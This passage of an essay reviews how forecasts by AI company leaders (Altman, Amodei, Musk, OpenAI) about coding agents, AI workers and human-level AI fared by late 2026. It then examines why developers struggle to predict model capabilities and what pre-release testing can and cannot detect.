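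An engineer who failed at three out of four open-ended problems would not be considered a good mid-level engineer, so by this standard the forecast failed in 2025 and came close to being true around the middle of 2026. The standard is lenient in one respect, because another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. It may be too strict in another, because a session succeeded only if the user never had to correct the agent, and mid-level engineers sometimes need correcting. Zuckerberg's hope for Meta was clearly not met. The Llama 4 models Meta released in April 2025 were poor at programming, and the company had no model close to the best until 2026.

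In April 2025, according to Michigan Public, he also forecast that AI would do "maybe half the development" on one project at Meta "in the next year probably". That was due in April 2026, but outsiders can't check it without a figure from Meta for that project. Half of the code would have been quite an easy target by then, given that Anthropic was at 80 percent a month later. Half of the development is harder, since it includes deciding what to build and checking that it works. AI's share of the code can be very different from its share of the development, since Meta's internal code grew much faster than the number of new features.

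### Amodei's forecast for January 2027

Amodei made a bolder prediction at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. In Nolan's paraphrase, he said the industry might be only six to twelve months away from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. That window began in July 2026 and ends in January 2027. The forecast covers tasks he had left to programmers ten months earlier, including app design and security.

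AI has clearly moved in that direction. In October 2025 Cherny still insisted that an engineer should review every line of code. ITPro reports that Anthropic has since released test versions of tools that let agents approve changes on their own, although it warns that they may miss bugs and security holes. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's hiring managers now care more about judgement and independence and less about technical expertise, and that junior posts make up a smaller share of its technical hiring.

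The "all" in the forecast will almost certainly prove wrong in January. In its November prospectus, Anthropic said that people still led the development of its models. OpenAI estimated that its agents still needed help with most of the longer research tasks in October. *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (Tech Newsday, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that when Claude writes 90 percent of the code, "you need just as many software engineers", who edit its work, write the hardest parts or supervise groups of agents.

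Amodei named no measure for "most," so his prediction could be judged right or wrong. By lines of code, Anthropic passed that mark before May 2026. For the share of projects that AI directs, the nearest published figure is the 26 percent for research and development, a broader field than software engineering that includes choosing what to study. A fair test would sample ordinary software projects at many companies and count how many an agent took from first request to working release without an engineer stepping in.

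## How did predictions of autonomous AI workers and human-level AI turn out?

Judging forecasts of AI workers and human-level AI depends even more on interpretation than judging forecasts about programming. A company can count lines of code, but there is no agreed measure of an AI worker or of being smarter than a person. The table gives the key words of five well-known forecasts, with Sam Altman's split in two because its halves turned out differently.

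| Forecast | Made | Due | At the due date | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI: "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | January 2025 | End of 2025 | True in programming, hardly anywhere else | True in programming, spreading to other work |
| Altman: and "materially change the output of companies" | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Little sign of it | True of a few AI developers, unproven elsewhere |
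| Kevin Weil, OpenAI: "ChatGPT doing things in the real world for you" | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Possible but unreliable, and few people used it | Much more reliable, number of users unknown |
| Elon Musk, xAI: AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | April 2024 | End of 2025 | Missed | Arguable; Musk now says 2026 or 2027 |
| OpenAI: "an intern-level AI research assistant" | October 2025 | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements | Unchanged |
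| Anthropic: "powerful AI" | March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Final date not reached | Undecided |

### Did agents join the workforce?

In *Reflections*, Altman (2025) was much less sure about agents than about AI in general. He wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as people at most mental work). In the next sentence, on agents, he wrote only "we may see". VentureBeat (2025) quoted him correctly, but under a heading that left out the "may" and had agents joining the workforce "this year".

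A few agents doing work that companies pay for would be enough to fulfill Altman's forecast of the "first AI agents", and coding agents did that in 2025. By October they were probably writing about half of the code that Anthropic merged. The forecast was arguably out of date when Altman made it, since programmers were already assigning work to Devin over Slack in 2024.

Newport thinks Altman meant more than this and expected people to assign projects to an agent as they would to an employee. If so, the forecast failed outside programming. That October, the best agent matched a professional on only 2.5 percent of freelance projects. Axios reported in a newsletter reviewing the year that businesses had hesitated to hand much work to models that still made mistakes. Aaron Levie, who runs the cloud storage company Box, told the newsletter that office work is "10 times messier" than engineering.

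OpenAI had not got far with using agents for its own office work. In October 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen described to Altman software in which his agent and a colleague's would settle most matters between them and consult people only when necessary. He asked how far OpenAI was from using it internally, and Altman answered, "Very far", in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. Agents therefore weren't yet handling routine office work at the company best placed to try it, though this doesn't prove that the technology was far off, because OpenAI may have been working on other things.

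### Did they change what companies produce?

Good evidence on company output in 2025 is scarce, but OpenAI's own sales give a sense of scale. The company had cut its forecast for that year's revenue from agents to $1.4 billion. The US economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so

$1.4 billion ÷ $30 trillion ≈ 0.005%

Even if all the customers were American and got ten dollars' worth of extra output for every dollar they spent, the gain would be about 0.05 percent of the US economy. Other companies sold agents too, so the true figure was higher, but it would have to be many times higher to show up in national statistics.

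Altman wrote about companies, though, and a handful could have changed a great deal without noticeably affecting the national figures. The AI developers are the obvious candidates, but their own evidence of change in 2025 is modest. Anthropic's staff estimated a 50 percent gain in productivity, but METR's experiment that spring had shown that programmers can badly overestimate such gains.

The evidence is stronger for 2026. METR estimates that AI helped Anthropic improve its models about twice as fast that year as a year earlier. Meta released 36 percent more new and improved features, perhaps with help from agents. If doubling the pace of a company's main work counts as material, this half of the forecast came true at Anthropic some months late. Both companies develop AI, so showing that it came true more widely would require similar figures from banks, retailers or manufacturers.

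### Altman's concession

Altman discussed the slow pace of change on David Senra's podcast, released on 23 August 2026 according to the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026). Senra raised a prediction by Tobi Lütke, the head of the online-shop company Shopify, that 2026 would be the year every business was up for grabs, which Altman doubted.

In Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*, Altman said he had expected "much more disruption" very quickly after GPT-4, which appeared in 2023. "I was wrong about a few things", he said, including the speed, because "the economy just has so much inertia". People keep buying from the same company and want to keep using their tools in the same way. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* quotes his conclusion: "I think it means we've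 all been too ambitious on timelines."

Altman's concession covered only how quickly software companies would face new competition after GPT-4. He didn't mention his statement about agents, and The Next Web points out that he didn't say which of OpenAI's forecasts he now considers wrong or how far off they were. He also conceded nothing about the models' abilities, saying that the smartest models were about as smart as the smartest people and would soon be smarter. He mostly blamed products, saying that nobody had yet done for AI what the iPhone did for the smartphone. As an example, he said that he has OpenAI's Codex but still scrolls through his inbox looking for the least painful message to open.

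Inertia probably explains much of why managers kept giving work to employees instead of agents in 2026, when agents had become useful for many jobs. It explains less of this in 2025, because a manager who saw an agent fail at a task had good reason to give the task back to an employee.

### ChatGPT in the real world

Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, made his forecast in an interview in Davos on 21 January 2025. Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025) reports that his examples were filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations, and that he said, "We're going to be able to do that, no question". Newport later remembered the second example as hotel rooms.

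OpenAI released Operator two days later. Weil must have known about it, so his forecast was partly a product announcement. The forecast came true almost at once as a claim about what the software would be able to do, since Operator could fill in forms and use booking sites, though not reliably. In its launch coverage, Axios (2025) saw only "slightly easier ways to buy concert tickets and order grocery deliveries".

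But Weil also described ChatGPT shifting from answering questions to doing things, and that didn't happen in 2025. A few months after ChatGPT agent launched, fewer than 3 percent of subscribers were using it.

In Axios's look back at 2025, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, in effect renewed the forecast. She said that in a year, answering questions would be "the least useful thing AI can do", and assistants would run constantly in the background and get things done. That forecast falls due about now. OpenAI has built the kind of assistant she described, Dots, but her claim about answering questions remains unmet, or at least unknown without usage figures for Dots.

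### Smarter than any one human

In March 2024, Musk wrote on X that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year" and probably smarter than all humans combined by 2029, as FOX 35 Orlando reported in *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'*. He repeated the forecast on 8 April in a live conversation with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's oil fund (Norges Bank Investment Management, *Elon Musk*, 2024). He introduced it with "My guess is" and gave the date as "probably around" the end of 2025, as quoted in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024).

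By then AI systems could recall more facts than anyone alive and had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. But they failed at almost all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The index is a demanding test because its projects come from many trades, and no single person could match a professional in all of them. Still, a competent freelancer could probably have beaten the AI score of 2.5 percent by working only in their own trade, so Musk's prediction was wrong.

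In January 2026, Musk moved back his date for AI "smarter than any human". He said in Davos that it might arrive by the end of that year and would come "no later than next year", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. His date for AI smarter than all of humanity had also slipped, from 2029 to 2030 or 2031. At the end of the session, he told the audience that, for quality of life, it was better to be "an optimist and wrong rather than a pessimist and right". In April 2024 his deadline for AI smarter than any human had been almost 21 months away. In January 2026 his outer deadline, the end of 2027, was about 23 months away. Because the deadline had moved back about as fast as time had passed, it was little help in predicting when such AI would arrive.

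The claim has become harder to dismiss since then. An AI that does professional-quality work on 41 percent of freelance projects may well beat any one person who tried all of them. AI has also gone from solving olympiad problems to solving open problems in mathematics research. Musk never said whether "smarter" meant broader or better than every human at every kind of thinking. His description arguably fits the best systems of December 2026 in the first sense but not the second, because professionals still did better work on most of the same freelance projects. His renewed forecast is undecided, with weeks left until its earlier date and a year until its later one.

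### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's goal was more useful to outsiders than the other forecasts because the company announced this internal target almost a year ahead. In an October 2025 livestream, Altman said "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). He added in a written summary that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and that OpenAI might totally fail at the goal.

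On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the goal of building an AI intern "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Several of its figures show heavy use:

- Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that the research staff worked.
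- The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.
- Researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, when OpenAI started counting, though they also had much more computing power.
- Fewer people were asking colleagues for technical help, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions.

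Success rates are better evidence than working hours or bills, because an agent that spends a day failing adds as much to those totals as one that succeeds. OpenAI reported that success rates had generally risen between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

The definition also covers tasks of a few days, and OpenAI's October success rates for unaided agents allow a rough guess about those. Going from two-to-four-hour tasks to four-to-eight-hour ones multiplied the success rate by 0.35 ÷ 0.46, or about 0.76. Two more doublings lead to tasks of 16 to 32 hours, which is two to four working days:

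0.35 × 0.76 × 0.76 ≈ 0.20

If the pattern holds, agents finish about one in five such tasks on their own. That would be a poor result for an independent researcher, but an intern gets help and the definition includes human direction, so an agent with a supervisor should succeed more often.

Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded itself. Fortune (2026) also attributed the result to OpenAI's "own metrics". The definition matters most because the public had little idea in 2025 what an intern would have to do. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, which reported the plan, asked what the term meant and settled for describing ChatGPT with added functions. OpenAI would probably have failed under a stricter definition, such as an agent that finishes most multi-day tasks without help.

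Still, the definition OpenAI chose fairly describes what interns do, and the evidence broadly fits it. OpenAI most likely met this goal on time. It also volunteered some of the figures that critics can use against it, including how often people had to step in.

It is too early to tell whether OpenAI will meet its goal of a "true automated AI researcher" for March 2028. TechRadar quotes Altman as preferring this goal to an argument over the definition of AGI, but it will need a definition just as much. In August 2026, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote for OpenAI's researchers, and people still chose the research priorities. Planning and setting priorities are the main things that separate a researcher from an intern. The forum post *Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist at OpenAI* includes an extract from an essay in which Pachocki says he expects the current speed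 of progress to last until AI systems increasingly drive their own development. The extract gives no date more specific than "the next few years".

### Powerful AI by early 2027

In March 2025, when the government was asking for ideas for its AI plan, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. This forecast was firmer than the one its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made five months earlier in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thought such AI could come as early as 2026 but might also take much longer.

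Anthropic listed what it meant, which makes the forecast easier to check than Musk's:

| What powerful AI should be able to do | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Closest in mathematics; not shown across most fields |
| Use all the interfaces that a person uses for digital work | Largely there, with scores above people's on a standard test of computer use |
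| Work on complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, asking for help when needed | Often succeeds for hours, less often for days |
| Control laboratory and factory equipment through digital connections | Hard to judge, since most benchmarks cover only work on a computer |

Judged by this list, Anthropic will be closer to right than most people would have guessed in early 2025. To meet the two remaining criteria, AI would have to do Nobel-quality work in subjects such as biology, where testing an idea takes months of experiments, as well as in mathematics, where a proof can be checked at once. It would also have to be dependable over days and weeks. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development in September, which suggests that it is very capable but still needs human direction.

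The forecast's deadline is about the end of March 2027. Even then, people could disagree about whether a powerful model has "emerged", because a company could have one that it hasn't released.

In an August 2026 post on X, summarised by The Next Web, Amodei wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they hadn't yet delivered on their promises. He was referring to benefits such as curing cancer. Anthropic's list contains only abilities, so the forecast could come true before AI produces any cures.

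In January 2025, Altman said AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term", according to VentureBeat. That term ends in January 2029, so his forecast is also unresolved.

### What the scorecards count

Several websites now grade AI predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 12 forecasts on 15 August 2026. It had settled five of them and counted one as a hit:

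| Forecaster | Forecast | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | Deep learning outperforms radiologists within five years of 2016 | Missed |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, writer on AI risk | AI wins gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | Hit |
| Musk | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman | Agents join the workforce in 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei | AI writes 90 percent of code | Missed |

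To its credit, the Ledger states how it grades each claim, links to dated evidence, keeps a history of changes and has two AI models check its verdicts. For the Hinton and Yudkowsky entries, those models were DeepSeek V4 and Grok. Using Grok is slightly awkward because the site also grades Musk, whose company makes it.

One correct prediction in five is a poor basis for judging developers, however. Even if the five were a random sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 72 percent. The sample isn't random, because the Ledger's editors picked what they call the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be bold. The history of the Hinton entry begins in June 2026, five years after that forecast fell due and after the other four had also fallen due. If the editors added all five that summer, they already knew the outcomes. People who expect fast progress also choose near dates,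 so the forecasts that can be checked first are more likely to be wrong.

Only three of the five predictions come from the heads of AI companies. Yudkowsky doesn't run one and has spent years warning about them. His hit comes from a bet with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who recorded in 2022 that he put the chance of a gold medal below 8 percent and that Yudkowsky put it above 16. Neither man said that gold was likely. If we take 16 and 8 percent as their forecasts, Yudkowsky's log score is ln 0.16, or about −1.8, and Christiano's is ln 0.08, or about −2.5. Yudkowsky was the better forecaster, but listing his forecast as a hit makes it look as if he had predicted the gold medal.

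Whether Hinton's prediction failed depends on the measure. He said that deep learning would do better than radiologists and that hospitals should stop training them. The Ledger graded him on whether AI had displaced radiologists, and found that their number in the US had grown by 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023. That growth refutes his advice about training, but it doesn't show whether software reads scans better than radiologists do, because hospitals could need more radiologists either way.

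The results change a lot when the same forecasts are graded more generously. In the strict column below, a forecast counts as correct only if the whole claim holds on its most natural reading, with evidence from outside the company. In the generous column, any reasonable reading is enough. Coding agents count as joining the workforce, and Amodei's forecast counts as correct if AI was writing 90 percent of all useful code at Anthropic by September 2025.

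| Forecasts counted | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| The Ledger's five | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only those by heads of AI companies | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| The same three, plus OpenAI's research intern | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The Ledger's 12 forecasts in August did not include the research intern, a goal that OpenAI declared met three weeks later. Its seven open forecasts include one by a sceptic, Yann LeCun, who put human-level AI about a decade away, so the final tally won't cover only optimists' forecasts.

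Another archive, Boys Who Cried AI, marks Musk's March 2024 post as incorrect because no system had surpassed any single human "across the full range of cognitive tasks" by 2025. That test is reasonable, but the wording is the archive's, not Musk's. The site's name, a reference to the boy who cried wolf, suggests that it is more likely to collect false alarms than forecasts that came true, so it is not a sound basis for calculating a success rate.

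## Do these misses show that developers cannot foresee what their next model will do?

These misses only partly show that developers cannot foresee what their next model will do. Developers can predict a model's test loss well and its average benchmark score fairly well, but nobody has shown that they can reliably predict when a particular ability will appear. Many of the shortfalls since 2022 are weak evidence because they came from high prices, a lack of users or overconfident promises.

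### Two opposite conclusions

If companies misjudge their own products, a dangerous ability could surprise them too. Eliezer Yudkowsky holds a similar view. When OpenAI published its test-loss series, he wrote in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. On the website for the book he wrote with Nate Soares, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* argues more broadly that nobody knows when smarter-than-human AI will arrive, and that there is a strong chance nobody will know until it is too late for governments to act.

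Other people find the same misses reassuring. They argue that developers exaggerate, so dangerous abilities will probably come later than developers claim, and society will have time to prepare. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the first half of this argument. In *AI Hype machine*, jsr6720 quotes them as writing that industry leaders "don’t have a good track record of predicting AI developments". That is a reason to distrust insiders who expect slow progress as well as those who expect fast progress. Gary Marcus comes closer to the full argument, since he thinks language models can never do what the agent companies promised.

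The security researcher Nicholas Carlini writes in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* that he wouldn't be surprised if models surpassed human experts within five years, or if they only became cheaper and better in ordinary ways. He expects something in between, but rejects confidence in either outcome.

The known misses are only weak evidence that developers cannot foresee what their next model will do. ChatGPT agent lost users partly because they didn't know what to ask of it, and a broken router spoiled GPT-5's first day. GPT-4.5 scored about as well as the computing power used to train it suggested. Behemoth and Gemini 3.5 Pro are better evidence, since Meta and Google reportedly found them less capable than planned. But the companies learned this from internal tests, before customers had the models.

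The acceleration in AI progress that began in 2024 weakens the reassuring conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, began to grow 90 percent faster in April 2024. Extending the old trend for two years would have predicted only about 53 percent of the actual improvement (1 ÷ 1.9). In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and credited reasoning models. Outsiders who expected the old pace to continue were wrong, but this doesn't prove that developers were surprised, because OpenAI had been working on reasoning in private.

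### How a model can improve and still get the answer wrong

Part of the problem lies in how researchers turn probabilities into test scores. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the steps for multiple-choice questions. The scorer keeps only the model's probabilities for the available answers and rescales them to add up to one:

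share of the correct answer = p(correct) ÷ sum of p over all available answers

The answer with the largest share counts as the model's choice, and the model gets one point or none. In this invented example, a larger model gives the correct answer twice as much probability but loses the point:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 10% | 20% |
| Most tempting wrong answer | 5% | 25% |
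| Two other wrong answers, combined | 5% | 5% |
| Correct answer's share | 50% | 40% |
| Loss on the correct answer | 2.30 | 1.61 |
| Result | Right | Wrong |

The larger model has learned more about the subject, which makes both the right answer and a plausible mistake more likely. A forecast of the loss covers only the probability of the correct answer. To predict the score, a developer also needs to know how the probability of each wrong answer will change.

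Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks. On a set of hard science questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90 percent of the questions. After the rescaling, only 40 percent of the questions had a correlation that high, and the final step, marking answers right or wrong, weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

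Those models had at most 13 billion parameters, which was small even then. The measurements also concern single questions, and the paper cites other research in which combining dozens of benchmarks made trends clearer. Average performance can therefore be quite predictable even when a particular skill isn't.

An agent's small errors add up over a long task, so a developer might see steady progress in reliability per step while users see an ability appear quite suddenly.

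### Newer ways to predict scores

Researchers have since become better at forecasting benchmarks. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) uses small models to predict the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Its predictions were within two percentage points on four of eight tasks and missed by an average of 6.9 points on the rest. The larger misses were partly because scores on those tasks fluctuated even between consecutive saved versions of the same model.

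*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) uses a simpler method, fitting benchmark accuracy directly to training compute without the loss, and concludes that accuracy is predictable. A month later, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reported that performance improves with scale on some tasks, levels off on some and gets worse on others, so no single simple curve can fit them all. The paper instead uses a neural network trained to predict each model's later scores from its earlier ones. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard S-shaped curve.

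These results are useful, but a low average error on known tasks doesn't give developers advance warning of a new ability. Most of these methods also predict what a model can do after pretraining, whereas customers use it after post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) addresses this by estimating the best reliably achievable score for a given pretraining budget, using data from thousands of published models. According to a lay summary of the paper, two teams with the same budget can produce models with very different abilities, but the upper limit follows an S-shaped curve that has stayed stable over time for most tasks. The exception was mathematical reasoning, and AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics.

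An S-shaped curve is hardest to use before the ability has appeared. Take two invented skills whose scores follow

score = 100 ÷ (1 + e^(−3(x − m)))

where x is log₁₀ of the training compute and m is the point at which the score reaches 50 percent. For one skill m is 26, and for the other it is 27. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 0.25 percent on the first and 0.01 percent on the second, so on a 100-question test it would most likely get zero on both. At about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the scores are 82 and 18 percent. The small model's results could not have told the developer which skill would arrive first.

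*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) describes a method that first predicts a general measure of ability from compute or release date, then uses that measure to predict the score on an agent benchmark. This gives forecasters more information because the general measure keeps rising while the agent score is stuck near zero. But the second step still requires some agents that succeed. Without them, researchers have to guess the level of general ability at which the agent score will start to rise.

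### Progress that the computing budget doesn't reveal

Post-training can change a model's abilities more than a large improvement in loss does. oaoage lists these figures from Kaplan's December 2026 article, with scores on Anthropic's own capability index:

| Model | Test loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its index score was ten points higher. The reasoning model o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. The comparison is rough because the index scores come from tests with different settings, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out. Still, o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5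 despite its higher loss, and a gap that large is hard to dismiss.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He objects to limiting AI development based on loss alone, partly because companies could respond by putting more effort into reinforcement learning.

Computing power is an even poorer guide when methods improve quickly. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, under half of what outsiders estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, a much weaker model from early 2025. backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes post-training, although a commenter there notes that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the claim covers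 only "most" models. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

New methods also make small trial runs less reliable. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that some innovations help little in small models and a lot in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer that trusted the small run would underestimate the large model. Meta may instead have overestimated Behemoth, if its trials missed the design's problems. Davidson thinks companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, which would let them notice such errors before they grow very large.

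In 2026 the relationship between loss and ability changed again. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since February, about seven times as fast as before. Radar Digital reports that measured capabilities did not speed up as much, and researchers disagree about why. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden change came from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but says OpenAI admits that its test sample was small.

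Pachocki has now made a forecast that people can check. He links groundbreaking results in mathematics to a loss of about 0.76 and expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). At the recent pace, OpenAI could go from 0.76 to that range in five or six months. But the forecast doesn't answer Yudkowsky's complaint, because "transformative capabilities" could mean anything from better medical research to better cyberattacks, and a safety team would prepare differently for each.

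### Which biases inflate the number of misses?

Executives have reasons to make bold forecasts, and bold forecasts miss more often. Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt noted that Dario Amodei had an incentive to suggest that AI was progressing quickly and that his coding prediction had come true. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who had an incentive to praise scaling while OpenAI was raising money. Later, at a start-up with much less capital, he talked about training data running out. The timing doesn't prove a motive, since he could have changed his mind.

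When companies exaggerate in public what a model will do, more models count as misses, even if the engineers' private forecasts were good. Companies can also talk expectations down, as Sam Altman did when he launched GPT-4.5, and a disappointing result then looks planned.

The press also reports misses more often than successes, because a late flagship model is a better story than one that arrives on time. Suppose companies make 100 private forecasts and 30 of them fail. If reporters learn about half of the failures and a tenth of the successes, the public hears of 15 failures and seven successes. The failure rate then appears to be 68 percent instead of 30 percent. A list of shortfalls is even more selective because it excludes every ability that arrived earlier or turned out stronger than developers expected.

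Secrecy hides failures as well as successes, so there could be more misses than outsiders know about. Even when a company lets evaluators in, the public may not see all the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check how well the evidence supports them.

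Greenblatt proposes that Anthropic publish forecasts for the next three to 12 months with clear criteria, such as which software tasks AI will be able to do alone. He also trusts precise statements in official safety documents more than remarks in interviews, because companies have more ways of catching errors in the documents. He worries that criticism like his might discourage executives from making predictions at all.

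### Why an average error is not a safety margin

A developer could have a perfect average record and still be dangerously wrong. Suppose it forecasts when ten dangerous abilities will appear. Eight arrive three months late and two arrive 12 months early:

average error = (8 × 3 − 2 × 12) ÷ 10 = 0 months

The developer looks too optimistic about eight of the ten abilities, because they arrive later than it forecast. If it has each safeguard ready on the forecast date, those eight safeguards are ready three months before they are needed, but the other two abilities exist for a year before theirs are ready.

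Correcting for the developer's apparent optimism would make the two largest misses worse. The typical forecast is three months too early, so someone might add three months to all ten. Eight forecasts would then be exactly right, but the other two abilities would arrive 15 months before their forecast dates instead of 12.

The spread of the errors is more useful for planning than their average. The standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is

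√((8 × 3² + 2 × 12²) ÷ 10) = √36 = 6 months

Even preparing six months ahead would leave the two early abilities without safeguards for half a year. The developer would need a 12-month lead to cover both, and with so few past cases, it can't know whether the next surprise will be larger. Similarly, if most executives' forecasts were too bold, that is evidence about the usual error, but a rare dangerous ability could still come early.

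### False alarms and missed warnings

How much lead time to pay for depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If preparation costs C and would prevent a loss of L, and the chance of needing it is p, it is worth paying for when

p × L > C, which means p > C/L

For instance, if safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent $5 billion in damage, preparing makes sense whenever the chance of that damage is above 1 percent. A forecaster could then be right to prepare for something that has only a 2 percent chance of happening.

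The people who pay for preparation are often not the ones who would suffer the damage. If the developer in this example would bear only a tenth of the damage, its own threshold would be 10 percent. At a probability of 5 percent, the developer would save money on average by waiting, but society would lose.

False alarms also do harm that a single calculation leaves out. They can delay useful products, and people who have heard many wrong warnings may ignore a correct one. Overestimating useful abilities can be harmful too. Meta, for example, planned deep staff cuts around agents that then improved more slowly than it expected.

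A company can usually correct a false alarm by releasing the product later or relaxing a restriction, but it may not be able to correct a missed warning. If it has already published a model's weights, other people have copies, and no later safeguard will remove the dangerous ability from all of them. This is a good reason to tolerate many more false alarms than missed warnings when the possible harm is severe and irreversible. The two mistakes are about equally harmful when the forecast is only about whether a spreadsheet assistant will be late.

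### A weak launch doesn't set a ceiling

Models often get better after a poor first impression, because developers can improve the post-training or harness without repeating the pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same test loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index.

Sometimes a model's score can be raised without further training. Another Anthropic model scored higher on a test of computer use after changes to its zoom tool and harness. A test score is therefore a lower limit on what the model can do, and it may be far below what a skilled and patient user would get. If the weights are public, people outside the developer may find the better method.

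Improvement isn't guaranteed. The reputation of the public version of Llama 4 Maverick never recovered, and better tools may do little for a model that has little relevant knowledge.

### What testing before release adds

A developer that can't predict an ability may still detect it before customers get the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes how companies decide in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Evaluators might then ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without it. The difference between the groups' success rates is an estimate of how much the model helps.

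This is more direct evidence than a loss curve, and setting the threshold first makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. But rare successes are easy to miss. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1 percent of attempts, there is a 61 percent chance that a test with 50 independent attempts will produce no successes (0.99⁵⁰). After release, 1,000 attempts would produce about ten successes.

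The tests are also becoming harder to run well. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR is finding abilities harder to measure as models improve. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a review of an earlier Anthropic model, called the model's release correct but warned that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and was not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5.

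Testing before release comes too late to protect the developer, whose staff may already be using the model for research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They could see problems during development that a test of the finished product would miss. They would also need to retest a model whenever it gets new tools or more post-training, since results from the launch version may no longer hold.
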